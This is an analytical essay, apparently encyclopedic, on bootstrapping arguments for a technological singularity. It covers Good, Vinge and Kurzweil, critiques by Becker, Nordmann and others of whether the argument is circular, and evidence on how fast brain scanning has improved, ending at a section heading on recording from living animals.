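# Bootstrapping arguments for a technological singularity: do faster tools speed up brain research and their own improvement?

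## What is the bootstrapping argument for a singularity?

A technological singularity is a supposed future period in which technology advances so fast that it transforms human life beyond prediction. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function has no finite value. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply the word to history. According to Becker's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), von Neumann's friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled in an obituary of him a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before.

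Later writers have used the word both more widely and more narrowly. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) contrasts a loose sense with a strict one. The loose sense is ever more rapid change with unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers takes the core sense to be an intermediate one, an intelligence explosion, in which machines able to design better machines set off a rapid rise in machine intelligence. The definition in the first sentence above is the loose one, and an intelligence explosion is one way such a period might begin.

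Forecasters who expect a singularity usually offer a mechanism as well as a trend. They argue that each generation of technology helps to produce the next, so progress reinforces itself. This bootstrapping argument has two forms. In the first, called the brain loop here, better tools speed up brain science, brain science leads to smarter machines, and those machines build better tools. In the second, the tool loop, better tools directly speed up the making of still better tools, without brain science. Critics say the argument is circular because it assumes capabilities whose arrival it was meant to explain.

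### Linear, exponential and faster growth

A quantity grows linearly when each period adds the same amount to it, and exponentially when each period multiplies it by the same factor. Growth can also be faster than exponential in more than one way, and it matters a good deal which one a forecaster means. For example, suppose a computer's speed is 1 in year 0.

| Kind of growth | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
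|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: speed rises by 1 each year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Exponential: speed doubles each year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Double exponential: one doubling in the first year, then two, four and eight | 1 | 2 | 8 | 128 | 32,768 |
| Speed explosion: the first doubling takes two years, each later one half as long as the one before | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | no finite value |

Double exponential growth soon becomes enormous but stays finite at every date, whereas the speed explosion becomes infinite in a finite time. Its doublings take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before the fourth year ends.

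Chalmers traces that last pattern to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who set it out in 1985. Suppose each doubling of computer speed takes designers two years of work at their original speed. If the designers are programs running on those computers, they speed up with each doubling, so the second takes them one year and the third six months. Chalmers adds that the laws of physics would keep speeds from becoming infinite, though perhaps the limit is far beyond human speed.

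### Good: machines that design machines

The central inference of the tool loop comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked under Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) imagined a machine that cost perhaps $100 million and could design a better one. He thought that an "explosion" would then clearly occur and that people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines.

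Later writers mostly quote a longer paper, Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

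Chalmers makes one step of the inference explicit. Suppose humans build a machine that is better than any human at designing machines. It can then design a machine better than the best one humans can design. Since humans designed the first machine, it can design one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each later successor.

Good used the idea to answer a colleague, B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since it is easier to make a human brain by having a child. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a poor investment. But he argued that if engineers could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for about double the cost, and that Bowden had overlooked the consequences of doing so.

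This inference does not mention the brain, but much of the 1965 paper is about it. Good opens the paper by saying that designers need to understand more about "the human brain or human thought or both". Good then develops a theory of how the brain stores memories and meanings, adapting the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that a thought corresponds to the activity of a large assembly of neurons. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain a vast artificial neural network and would learn as a child does, from reward and correction. Its builders would then not have to solve every problem about meaning beforehand, because the network would learn much of what it needed.

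Good was careful not to overstate this dependence. In the paper's conclusions, Good wrote that the brain would only "partly" suggest the design, and that the first ultraintelligent machine might contain no large neural network after all. In the earlier lecture, Good had pointed out that engineers might manage to copy the brain's structure without understanding it. The designers of later machines would themselves be ultraintelligent, and Good declined to guess what principles they would use. In Good's argument, then, knowledge of the brain helps to produce the first machine but plays no part in the explosion that follows.

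### Vinge: a runaway by several routes

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought the word "singularity" into this discussion in 1983. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) connected the word to Good's argument. He considered the creation of greater-than-human intelligence essential to the singularity. Once such intelligence drives progress, he argued, human models of the future fail because humans no longer shape events. In Vinge's reading, von Neumann had still been thinking of ordinary technical progress.

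Vinge also argued that the change would be fast. Animals adapt to problems and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can imagine "what if" scenarios in their heads. On this analogy, machines that run such simulations much faster still would be as far ahead of humans as humans are of other animals. Progress would then include creating even more intelligent entities in even less time.

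Good considered one kind of machine, but Vinge listed four ways to reach superhuman intelligence: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks and their users could do so together, people could become so closely joined to computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists could find ways to improve the human intellect. The first three depend largely on better computer hardware. Based on the steady improvement of hardware over previous decades, Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030.

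Brain science plays a small part in Vinge's argument. High-bandwidth links into the visual system, for example, would require knowledge of its fine structure. But Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence with computers might well be easier than building an artificial mind from scratch, because researchers could do it without first "figuring out what we really are". Runaway improvement requires only that the new intelligences, of whatever kind, are good at making better ones.

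Vinge also described what would happen if the argument failed. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, and the hardware of 1992 could then have been as much as ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. In that case, computers would become very powerful, but their performance would level off early in the 21st century because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips.

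### Kurzweil: the law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil added a general theory of acceleration and a detailed account of how brain research could lead to a singularity. He presented the theory in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), and expanded it into a book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is a claim about any evolutionary process, including technology, which he considers the continuation of biological evolution. He argues that the rate of progress rises exponentially through positive feedback, because the methods produced at one stage are used to create the next. He also describes a second feedback loop, in which people put more resources into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of exponential growth itself increases. His example is the computer industry, which consisted of a handful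 of projects in the 1940s and had revenues of more than a trillion dollars by 2005.

Kurzweil also uses the law to answer the objection that every trend runs out. He accepts that any single approach to a problem, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-shaped curve in which growth is slow, then rapid, then levels off. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is one such curve, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019. He claims that a new paradigm takes over each time an old one nears its limit, so that a chain of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth. The essay also gives equations relating computer power to knowledge of how to build computers.

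Kurzweil's main evidence comes from computing. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, on a scale where exponential growth makes a straight line. The points curved upwards, which means growth was faster than exponential. Speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time of the essay. The machines belonged to five successive paradigms, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, and growth continued through each change. The essay also includes curves for DNA sequencing, computer memory, communications and the number of computers on the Internet.

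The second body of evidence, Kurzweil's chart of milestones in biological and technological history, covers a much longer span. It plots the number of years before the present on one axis and the time to the next milestone on the other. The gap between milestones shrinks from two billion years, between the origin of life and the first complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. To answer the complaint that he had chosen the milestones himself, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and found the same pattern. Becker objects that such a chart shows a countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale, not an exponential trend.

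Kurzweil concluded from these data that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. At that pace, the twenty-first century would produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, about a thousand times as much as the twentieth century.

### The brain loop, step by step

Kurzweil wrote that enough hardware is necessary for machine intelligence but not sufficient, because someone must also supply the "software of intelligence". He thought engineers might do this by training large neural networks or by having computers read the world's literature. But he considered the "most compelling scenario" to be reverse engineering the brain, which means working out how it functions well enough to build a machine on the same principles.

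The argument starts with improvements in computers and brain scanners. Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He expected ordinary computers to reach that capacity within a couple of decades, and scanners to improve alongside them. Researchers could already examine a frozen brain slice by slice, and imaging from outside the skull was gaining resolution with each generation of equipment. Kurzweil forecast that nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, would eventually travel through the brain's capillaries and record every relevant feature from close by.

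Researchers would then use the scans to model brain regions. Kurzweil's chief example was the engineer Lloyd Watts's model of part of the human auditory system, which drew on studies of particular types of neuron and their connections. Watts turned the model into software that could locate and identify sounds in real time, with many of the properties of human hearing. Kurzweil expected researchers to model the whole brain this way, region by region.

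The next step is to derive principles from the models. Kurzweil argued that a builder of intelligent machines would need the methods each brain region uses to process information, but would not have to copy every connection, because the wiring within any one region is highly repetitive. Those methods should be far more compact than a full map of the connections. The genome, which specifies the brain's initial design, holds only about a billion bytes, or perhaps a hundred million without its redundancies.

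Engineers could then refine these methods and run them on electronics millions of times faster than neurons. The resulting machines would combine human pattern recognition with advantages computers already have, such as exact memory and the ability to copy skills between machines in seconds. In *The Singularity*, a 2001 interview with the website Edge, Kurzweil predicted that computers fifteen or twenty years later would follow biologically inspired models, which people would devise largely by understanding how the brain works.

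What closes the loop is the work that such machines do. Once they can engineer technology as humans do, only much faster, Kurzweil expects them to improve technology in general and their own designs in particular. Better scanners and computers are part of that general improvement, although he does not single them out at this point. As numbered premises, the argument runs:

- B1. Each generation of computers and instruments lets researchers scan brains faster and in finer detail.
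- B2. With finer scans and faster computers, researchers can build accurate models of brain regions.
- B3. From these models researchers can extract the principles on which human intelligence works.
- B4. Engineers can build machines on those principles that match human abilities and then exceed them.
- B5. Such machines will produce better computers and scanners than people could, and sooner.
- B6. No step in the cycle is so slow, or becomes so much harder with time, that it cancels the gains made elsewhere.
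- Conclusion: brain science and machine intelligence will speed each other up until technology advances fast enough for a singularity.

One variant bypasses B3 through whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of one particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Kurzweil notes that researchers would need to understand local processes in the brain to make one, but not necessarily all the higher-level ones. Chalmers bases a separate argument for human-level AI on emulation: the brain is a machine, people will become able to emulate it, and the emulation will be an AI. He also observes that Kurzweil's dates for human-level AI are based on estimates of when people will be able to emulate an entire brain.

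### The tool loop

In a modest form of the tool loop, people remain the designers and ordinary technology helps them work faster. Becker illustrates Kurzweil's version with the potter's furnace, which made smelting possible and so led to metalworking and to bronze and steel tools. Kurzweil's own modern example is computer-aided design, which lets engineers develop the next generation of computers more quickly.

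The ambitious form is Good's, in which machines take over the designing. Kurzweil adopts it too, and conveys the scale with a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. A year would be like a millennium for them, and among the first things they would make is technology to become more intelligent still. The premises of the two forms fit together as follows:

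- T1. People use each generation of tools to design and make the next.
- T2. Better tools shorten that work, so that new generations arrive at shorter intervals.
- T3. Machines will come to surpass all humans at designing machines.
- T4. A machine that surpasses its designers in this way can design a machine better than itself, and so can each of its successors.
- T5. The gains do not shrink too quickly from one round to the next, and no bottleneck, meaning a step that faster tools fail to shorten, sets the pace of the whole.
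- Conclusion: technology will advance faster and faster, and once machines do the designing, an intelligence explosion will follow.

T1, T2 and T5 alone would support the claim that progress accelerates under human direction. Only T3 and T4 add the claim of an explosion. Chalmers defends a claim closely related to these two premises, provided that nothing, such as a war or a deliberate ban, prevents intelligent systems from using their capacities.

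Good, Vinge and Kurzweil treat the final premise of each list, B6 and T5, very differently. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but gave no separate argument about the size of the gains. Vinge described a case in which T5 fails because complexity overwhelms chip designers. Kurzweil came closest to defending the premise. He argued that a growing species runs out of food and space, but an evolutionary process draws on its own accumulating order and the variety of its surroundings, and that these resources are "relatively unbounded".

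In his latest book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil still expects the singularity by 2045. According to The New Republic's review, *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, he expects "stunning rates of progress" once developers remove humans from the process of making AI. This is the tool loop in Good's form. In Kurzweil's scheme, the brain loop explains how people get the first machine with human abilities. From then on, machines improve their own designs without further brain science. T3 can therefore still come true if the brain loop fails at some premise, provided engineers build such machines another way.

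## Does the argument assume the capabilities it sets out to explain?

The brain loop starts with better brain scanners, but the most capable scanners in Kurzweil's account, nanobots, do not exist, so anyone who relies on the argument has to explain how engineers will build them. Critics object that Kurzweil's explanations depend on other inventions that do not exist either, including some that the scanners were supposed to make possible.

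### Scanners that need simulations

Becker gives the clearest example. In 2005 Kurzweil forecast that during the 2020s researchers would observe the working brain in fine detail from inside it. By 2024 he acknowledged that devices linking brains to computers had fallen behind his schedule, which he attributed to concerns about the safety of testing them on living human brains. He did not regard this as a serious obstacle, because he thought computers might soon simulate the brain well enough for engineers to develop scanners and interfaces without those tests. Becker objects that Kurzweil did not explain how anyone could build such simulations without already having the scanners.

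Besides lacking data, researchers would struggle to check a simulation that replaces safety trials. It would have to predict what a foreign object will do in living tissue, for example whether the object will block a capillary or change how nearby neurons fire. Researchers could trust those predictions only after comparing them with what devices had done in real brains, so they would still need the trials that the simulation was meant to replace. Animal experiments would help, but they would not show how far human brains respond in the same way.

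Kurzweil has made the same proposal for medicine in general. In a 2023 talk, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil* on the website LifeArchitect, he predicted that simulated humans would replace human trials, with a million or more simulated patients tested in a few days. He gave the example of Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine, saying that computers worked through several billion candidate mRNA sequences in two days and that human trials then took ten months. On those figures, the trials took more than 99 percent of the time. A simulation that shortened them would have to stand in for the whole human body, which is much harder than ranking molecules.

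Kurzweil introduced the nanobots to answer an objection. In *The Story of the 21st Century*, Zacks (2000) asked him how he had arrived at the idea of scanning a person's brain into a computer. Kurzweil said people had told him that scanners lacked the necessary resolution, so he came up with scanning from the inside. Asked whether this was already possible, he replied, "Every aspect of it is feasible today, except for the size and the cost." He said the law of accelerating returns would take care of both within thirty years.

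He based that date on engineers shrinking technology by a factor of 5.6 in each linear dimension per decade. In Partisan Review (2000), he pointed to "smart dust", flying sensors about a millimetre across with computers on board. Three decades at that rate would shrink a millimetre by a factor of about 176, to roughly 6 micrometres, which is a little less than the width of a red blood cell. The date therefore follows from the trend. But the smaller device would have about one five-millionth of the volume for its power supply, sensor and radio, and the trend is no evidence that these would still work.

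Becker quotes the chemist Fraser Stoddart, who shared a Nobel Prize for artificial molecular machines, as saying that it "just makes no sense" to extrapolate from a car or a bicycle to machines made of molecules. Stoddart was talking about machines a few nanometres across. A nanobot the size of a blood cell would be thousands of nanometres wide, so his objection applies more to its smallest parts than to the whole robot. Even so, the size difference set aside by "except for the size" may be most of the problem.

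In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a Palo Alto startup working on a less ambitious technology than the nanobot. According to Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, the company wants people to inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose. A cap containing magnetic coils would then control the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. The particles are not robots and carry no scanners. Subsense is still at the preclinical stage, with some experiments on mice, and the cap it showed was a non-working mock-up.

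### Borrowed trends and forgotten conditions

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, has criticised two habits of reasoning that appear in the nanobot forecast. One is to extend a trend measured in one field to another where no one has measured it. The other is to introduce something as a supposition and then treat it as a fact.

Nordmann (2008) writes in *Singular Simplicity* that forecasters of a singularity extend Moore's law indefinitely, although chip makers have never denied that it will run into physical limits. The forecasters then apply the same curve to nanotechnology, biotechnology and the cognitive sciences, which he calls extrapolating an extrapolation. Moore's law itself held for decades partly because chip makers adopted it as their road map and spent vast sums to keep up with it.

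Nordmann's main example is the brain-computer interface. In 2002 a person could send 2 bits a minute to a computer by thought, and by 2006 the figure was 40 bits, or about five letters. The argument was that such devices would be as fast as speech by 2020 if progress continued at that rate. Nordmann objects that users had to concentrate hard to send each bit, which made the procedure far more tedious than talking. To remove the need for such concentration, researchers would have to know much more about how particular thoughts correspond to physical processes in the brain, and the rising bit rate was not evidence that they would soon learn this.

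This forecast's date of 2020 fits Moore's law better than the interfaces' own short record, which supports Nordmann's suspicion about where the growth rate came from. The interfaces had become twenty times faster in four years, and at that pace they would have matched the speed of speech by about 2013. If their speed had instead doubled every two years from 2006, as in Moore's law, they would have reached 5,120 bits a minute in 2020. That is 640 letters, or nearly 130 short words, which is close to the speed of ordinary talk.

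In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains that Kurzweil sees curves like that of Moore's law everywhere he looks, including in the resolution of brain imaging. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a much older case of the same habit. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a general "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling, and he later extended it to human thought. He predicted that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

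The complaint about suppositions comes from an earlier paper, Nordmann's *If and Then* (2007), which describes sentences that open with a merely possible technology and continue with a consequence that demands attention now. By the end of the sentence, the technology seems bound to arrive. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional". For example, it is reasonable to say that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder, but it does not follow that anyone who doubts that research can conquer ageing is complicit in murder. *Against nanoethics*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, applies Nordmann's criticism to writing about molecular nanotechnology.

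Nordmann was writing mainly about ethicists, but forecasters can make the same mistake with the brain loop. A forecaster might write "If nanobots can record every relevant feature of the brain, researchers will be able to model it", which is debatable, and then begin the next sentence with "Once researchers have modelled the brain". Dropping the condition makes every later step look more certain than it is. If a forecaster gives each of the six premises B1 to B6 an 80 percent chance of being true, provided that the ones before it are true, the chance that all six are true is 0.8^6, or about 26 percent.

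When people drop the condition, they also stop asking whether anything in the present supports it. Nordmann contrasts this with global warming. When told that the Netherlands will be under water if present trends continue, people asked whether the trends were real and whether anyone could stop them, rather than drawing up an ethics for life under water.

He also suggests that specialists let weak forecasts pass because, in projects that span many disciplines, each expert has to trust what experts in the other fields promise. This matters a good deal when the fields depend on each other in a loop. A neuroscientist may count on nanotechnologists for a scanner, while the nanotechnologists count on faster computers and better software, which the software engineers hope to get from neuroscience. Each expert can be cautious about their own field and still contribute to a forecast that nobody has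 checked as a whole.

A forecaster can avoid this mistake by stating the conditions the forecast depends on. Fisher and Severini contrast the strong claim that a technological transformation is inevitable with the weaker claim that it is likely. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who makes the weaker claim on the condition that present trends in technology continue and superintelligence is technically feasible. Bostrom thinks both conditions probably hold but neither is guaranteed. In *Explorative Nanophilosophy*, Grunwald similarly defends speculation about future technology, as long as the people speculating are clear about what kind of knowledge it offers.

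### Three complaints that go by the name of circularity

An argument can describe feedback without being circular, as when a banker explains that a savings account grows because interest earns interest. The banker's forecast of the balance could still fail in three ways, and each matches something critics mean when they call the bootstrapping argument circular.

A technological loop can't start if each invention needs the other to exist first, however fast it would run once started. Becker raises this kind of objection about scanners and simulations.

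A banker who defends an assumed interest rate by pointing to the large balance he forecast from it is begging the question, which means using as a premise what the argument is supposed to establish. A forecaster would do the same by arguing that nanobots will arrive by 2030 because technology accelerates, and that technology will accelerate because nanobots will reveal how the brain works. Kurzweil comes close to this when he uses the law of accelerating returns to predict the scanners and then counts the results of scanning among the reasons to expect faster progress. He begs the question only if he has no other evidence for the law.

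The feedback loop might also be real but have a strength that nobody has measured, so the argument has to assume it. The biologist PZ Myers made this complaint in a dispute with Kurzweil over when people would understand the brain. Kurzweil had protested that his forecast was for two decades, not one. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, answered that the number made no difference, because Kurzweil had given no reason for any date beyond a "vague mantra" of exponential growth. In the lists of premises, B6 and T5 contain the assumption about the loop's strength.

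The order of events in the brain loop makes this problem worse. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarises an argument by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen that scientists would need a massive acceleration of progress to understand the brain in detail by 2045. Machines that outthink people might provide that acceleration, but in the brain loop they come after scientists understand the brain. The first time round the loop, researchers have only their own minds and whatever ordinary tools they can make, so the runaway stage cannot be the reason to expect quick progress. Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen and his co-author, Mark Greaves, had ignored the arguments in *The Singularity Is Near* and cited only the 2001 essay.

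Good's version of the tool loop largely avoids this problem. He assumes that people have already built a machine that starts the explosion, and he doesn't try to explain how they built it. His argument would become circular only if someone used the explosion as a reason to expect the first such machine soon.

### A worked example

Suppose that engineers grade brain scanners and brain simulators by quality, and that the best of each today is grade 3. Building a simulator always requires data from a scanner of the same grade. Progress beyond grade 3 then depends on how good a simulator engineers need to build a better scanner.

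If building a scanner of grade *n* requires a simulator of grade *n*, and building that simulator requires data from a scanner of grade *n*, neither technology can improve, however much anyone spends. Engineers who have reached grade 3 in both would need a grade 4 simulator to build a grade 4 scanner, but they would need data from a grade 4 scanner to build the simulator.

Now suppose that a scanner of grade *n* requires only a simulator of grade *n* − 1. Engineers can use today's grade 3 simulator to develop a grade 4 scanner. Data from that scanner lets them build a grade 4 simulator, which they use to develop a grade 5 scanner, and so on. The two technologies still depend on each other, but Becker's objection does not apply because the loop can start from existing technology.

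The example so far leaves out how long each round takes. The table gives the year each new grade of scanner arrives under three assumptions about how long the later grades take, if the first takes four years.

| Time needed for each new grade | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Grade 6 | Grade 7 | Grade 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as long as for the one before | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 | 7.75 |
| The same every time | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
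| Twice as long as for the one before | 4 | 12 | 28 | 60 | 124 |

All three rows start from the same grade 3 tools and follow the same rule about which tools are needed to build the next grade. In the top row, every later grade arrives before year 8. In the middle row, progress is steady. The bottom row has the same feedback, since nobody could build a grade 5 scanner without the grade 4 simulator, but progress becomes very slow because each new grade is so much harder to make than the last. A forecaster who expects the top row therefore needs evidence about how long the rounds last, because showing that the loop can start doesn't favor that row over the other two.

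The loop could also start and then stall. Suppose that grade 7 is the first scanner designed to travel through human blood vessels, and that regulators will accept a simulation in place of human trials only if it reproduces a living brain at grade 7. Engineers would then get stuck at grade 6, in the position Becker describes, unless they ran the trials. Companies already run human trials of cruder devices. Oreskovic reports that Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, has implanted chips in the brains of roughly a dozen people. At its strongest, then, Becker's objection counts against replacing human trials with simulations, as Kurzweil proposes. It does not show that engineers can never build the scanners, though they may have to build them at the speed of clinical trials.

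### What the defenders reply

Defenders reply that the first step needs only partial capabilities. In the interview with Zacks, Kurzweil described brain scanning, nanotechnology, AI and computing as fields that supply one another with tools, so that none has to wait until another is finished. He gave examples in Partisan Review, none of which needed nanobots. Carver Mead at Caltech had built electronic versions of the early stages of vision and hearing, and scientists in San Diego had modelled a set of lobster neurons and built electronic copies of them. Kurzweil's own speech recognition software transformed sound much as the brain does.

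Some historical examples support the bootstrapping argument. *What Singularity?*, the Foresight Institute's reply to Nordmann, argues that tinkerers have usually found things that work before scientists could explain them, and that the steam engine came a century before thermodynamics. Some loops of self-improvement also started from crude beginnings. People used machine tools to cut the parts for better machine tools, and programmers use one compiler, a program that turns code into machine instructions, to build its successor.

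The forecast also rests on more than the brain loop. In *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel praises Kurzweil for working out one plausible scenario, in which brain emulation produces the first human-level AI.

These points deal well with the missing first step, but they provide little evidence of how strong the feedback is. A working copy of a few lobster neurons shows that researchers can begin, but not how quickly they will be able to copy a human brain. Kurzweil himself said that even a complete database of the brain's features would not immediately let us understand how it works.

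Defenders answer the charge of begging the question mainly with the record of past trends. In the LifeArchitect transcripts, Kurzweil says that the amount of computation a dollar buys, after inflation, rose 75 quadrillion-fold between 1939 and 2024, which is about 56 doublings, or one every year and a half. He says he first drew the chart more than forty years ago, when he had only half of the curve, and predicted that it would continue. If so, he successfully forecast the second half and didn't just find the pattern afterwards. Measuring the price of computing doesn't require assuming nanobots or human-level AI, so an argument that starts from this record is not circular.

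The argument is still an induction from the past, so its strength depends on how closely the past record matches what is being forecast. It is strong for computing but much weaker for the brain. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the resolution of noninvasive brain scanners was doubling about every twelve months, which would have made it about half a million times better by 2024. Becker reports that it was not appreciably better in 2024 than in 2000. Progress in understanding the brain is even harder to measure, because there is no agreed unit for it and so nobody can plot it as they plot calculations per dollar. When a critic said that advances in scanning had not yet vastly increased knowledge of the brain, Kurzweil replied in a letter to *Commentary* by citing quantities that double every year, which don't measure that knowledge.

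Long trends also end, sometimes after surviving several changes of technology. Becker's example is the top speed of human travel. Two hundred years ago, the fastest way to travel was by horse, at about 35 miles an hour. Trains, cars, aeroplanes and rockets then raised the top speed exponentially, each taking over from the last much as Kurzweil describes for computers. The crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles an hour in May 1969. When Becker wrote, their record still stood and no new technology had taken over from the rocket to continue the trend.

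Nordmann doubts that technology in general has accelerated. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and computers. Nordmann, born in 1956, has seen much less change, apart from information technology and reproductive medicine. The Foresight Institute agrees that the technologies people meet in daily life have advanced more slowly. It blames public opposition, and says that basic science and computing kept advancing and built up a store of unused knowledge. This partly defends the trend but weakens the bootstrapping argument, because if opposition can hold back new technology for half a century, better tools alone do not determine how fast technology advances.

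The remaining reply is that the brain already exists. Kurzweil told Zacks that we have "an example of an intelligent entity in our midst", and that it is not hidden from us. This answers people who doubt that any physical system could have human-level intelligence. It also helps a little with the missing first step, because researchers can study the brain now instead of inventing intelligence from nothing.

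It does not help with the other two complaints, since an existence proof doesn't establish when something will be built. People knew from watching birds that flight was possible thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. Nordmann, drawing on the philosopher Alasdair Urquhart, distinguishes what is physically possible, which the laws of nature allow, from what is technically possible, which people can build. The brain proves only that human-level intelligence is physically possible. Nordmann also criticises Bostrom for writing that assuming AI is impossible or thousands of years away is at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. In Nordmann's view, Bostrom treats a lack of certainty as if it made the two outcomes equally likely. This is a fair criticism of the inference, but it gives no reason to think that such machines are far off.

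So the argument does not have to be circular. A forecaster can start the loop from existing tools and base the rate of progress in computing on measurements. What the replies leave open is how strong the feedback is at each of the other steps, and this is a matter of fact:

- When instruments and computers improve, how much less time and money does it take to map a brain?
- When researchers have ten times as much data about a brain, how much better can they explain what it does?
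- Do engineers need the brain's principles to build machines with human abilities, or can they get there another way?
- Have better tools in the past brought the next generation of tools sooner, after allowing for the extra people and money that went into the work?
- How much of AI research can AI systems now do, and which steps still have to wait for people, experiments or hardware?
- Does each round of improvement speed up the next by enough to make up for the greater difficulty of the problems that remain?

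## How much faster have better tools made the mapping of brains?

Premise B1, on faster and finer brain scanning, has held up much better for dead tissue than for living brains. Scanners for living people have improved far more slowly than Kurzweil forecast. Researchers who work on dead tissue went from mapping a worm with about 300 neurons in 1986 to mapping a fly with 166,000 in 2026.

### Scanners outside the skull

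In 2003, Kurzweil was already basing forecasts on the yearly doubling of scanner resolution. *Future to bring nanobots, expanded intelligence* (Ridley, 2003) reports that Kurzweil told a radiology conference in Boston that people would be able to reverse engineer the brain within 25 years, or by 2028, and called this projection conservative.

Kurzweil measured resolution by volume, so each doubling halves the volume of the smallest region a scanner can distinguish, and three doublings halve its width. In 2005 functional MRI, which follows brain activity indirectly through changes in blood flow, could distinguish regions one to three millimetres wide. Twenty-one yearly doublings would have made those regions 128 times narrower by 2026, or roughly 8 to 23 micrometres wide, which is about the size of a single neuron's cell body.

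The actual figure has hardly changed. The most powerful MRI scanner used on people is Iseult, near Paris. Its 11.7-tesla field is nearly four times as strong as that of a common 3-tesla scanner. *Human fMRI at 11.7T* (Obriot, Amor and colleagues, 2026) reports Iseult's first successful functional scans, which covered the whole brain in cubes 1.2 millimetres wide. The team also tried 0.8-millimetre cubes on two people, but those scans left out part of the brain. The team regards these results as a quality check and expects to reach finer resolutions later.

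Iseult's pictures of anatomy show a clearer improvement. In *In vivo imaging of the human brain with the Iseult 11.7-T MRI*, Boulant, Mauconduit and colleagues (2024) compared scanners of three strengths, using the same scan time of 4 minutes and 17 seconds and the same slice thickness of 1 millimetre. Each pixel was 0.5 millimetres wide at 3 tesla, 0.325 at 7 tesla and 0.2 at 11.7 tesla. The volume each pixel covered was therefore about six times smaller with the strongest magnet than with the weakest, an improvement that yearly doubling would have achieved in less than three years.

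Becker's claim that scanners were not appreciably better in 2024 than in 2000 is therefore a little harsh, but it is much closer to the truth than Kurzweil's forecast. Even these images are far from showing individual neurons. Denis Le Bihan, who founded the Iseult project, told AuntMinnieEurope that their resolution corresponds to the volume of a few thousand neurons.

Better computers could do little to speed up the development of the Iseult MRI scanner. According to *Commissioning of the Iseult CEA 11.7 T whole-body MRI*, the French atomic energy commission (CEA) launched the project in the early 2000s. Engineers needed five years of research and prototypes to settle the design, and the manufacturer took seven more to build the magnet. The magnet reached full strength in July 2019, and regulators allowed the first scans of living people in 2023.

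The stronger field also created new problems. It requires radio waves with a shorter wavelength, which excite different parts of the head unevenly, and it makes the images more sensitive to movement and vibration. Boulant and colleagues lost about two-thirds of their high-resolution scans to movement. In its first functional scans, of two volunteers, the team could not find the default mode network, a well-known set of regions that are active when a person rests. CEA's *A New Milestone for ISEULT* (2026) explains that changes in blood flow alter the signal by only a small percentage, so slight instabilities can hide them. Computers helped with these problems, for example by calculating radio pulses to suit each person's head. But volunteers still have to avoid moving, and computers did not shorten the time needed to build the magnet or carry out the safety trials.

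### Recording from living animals

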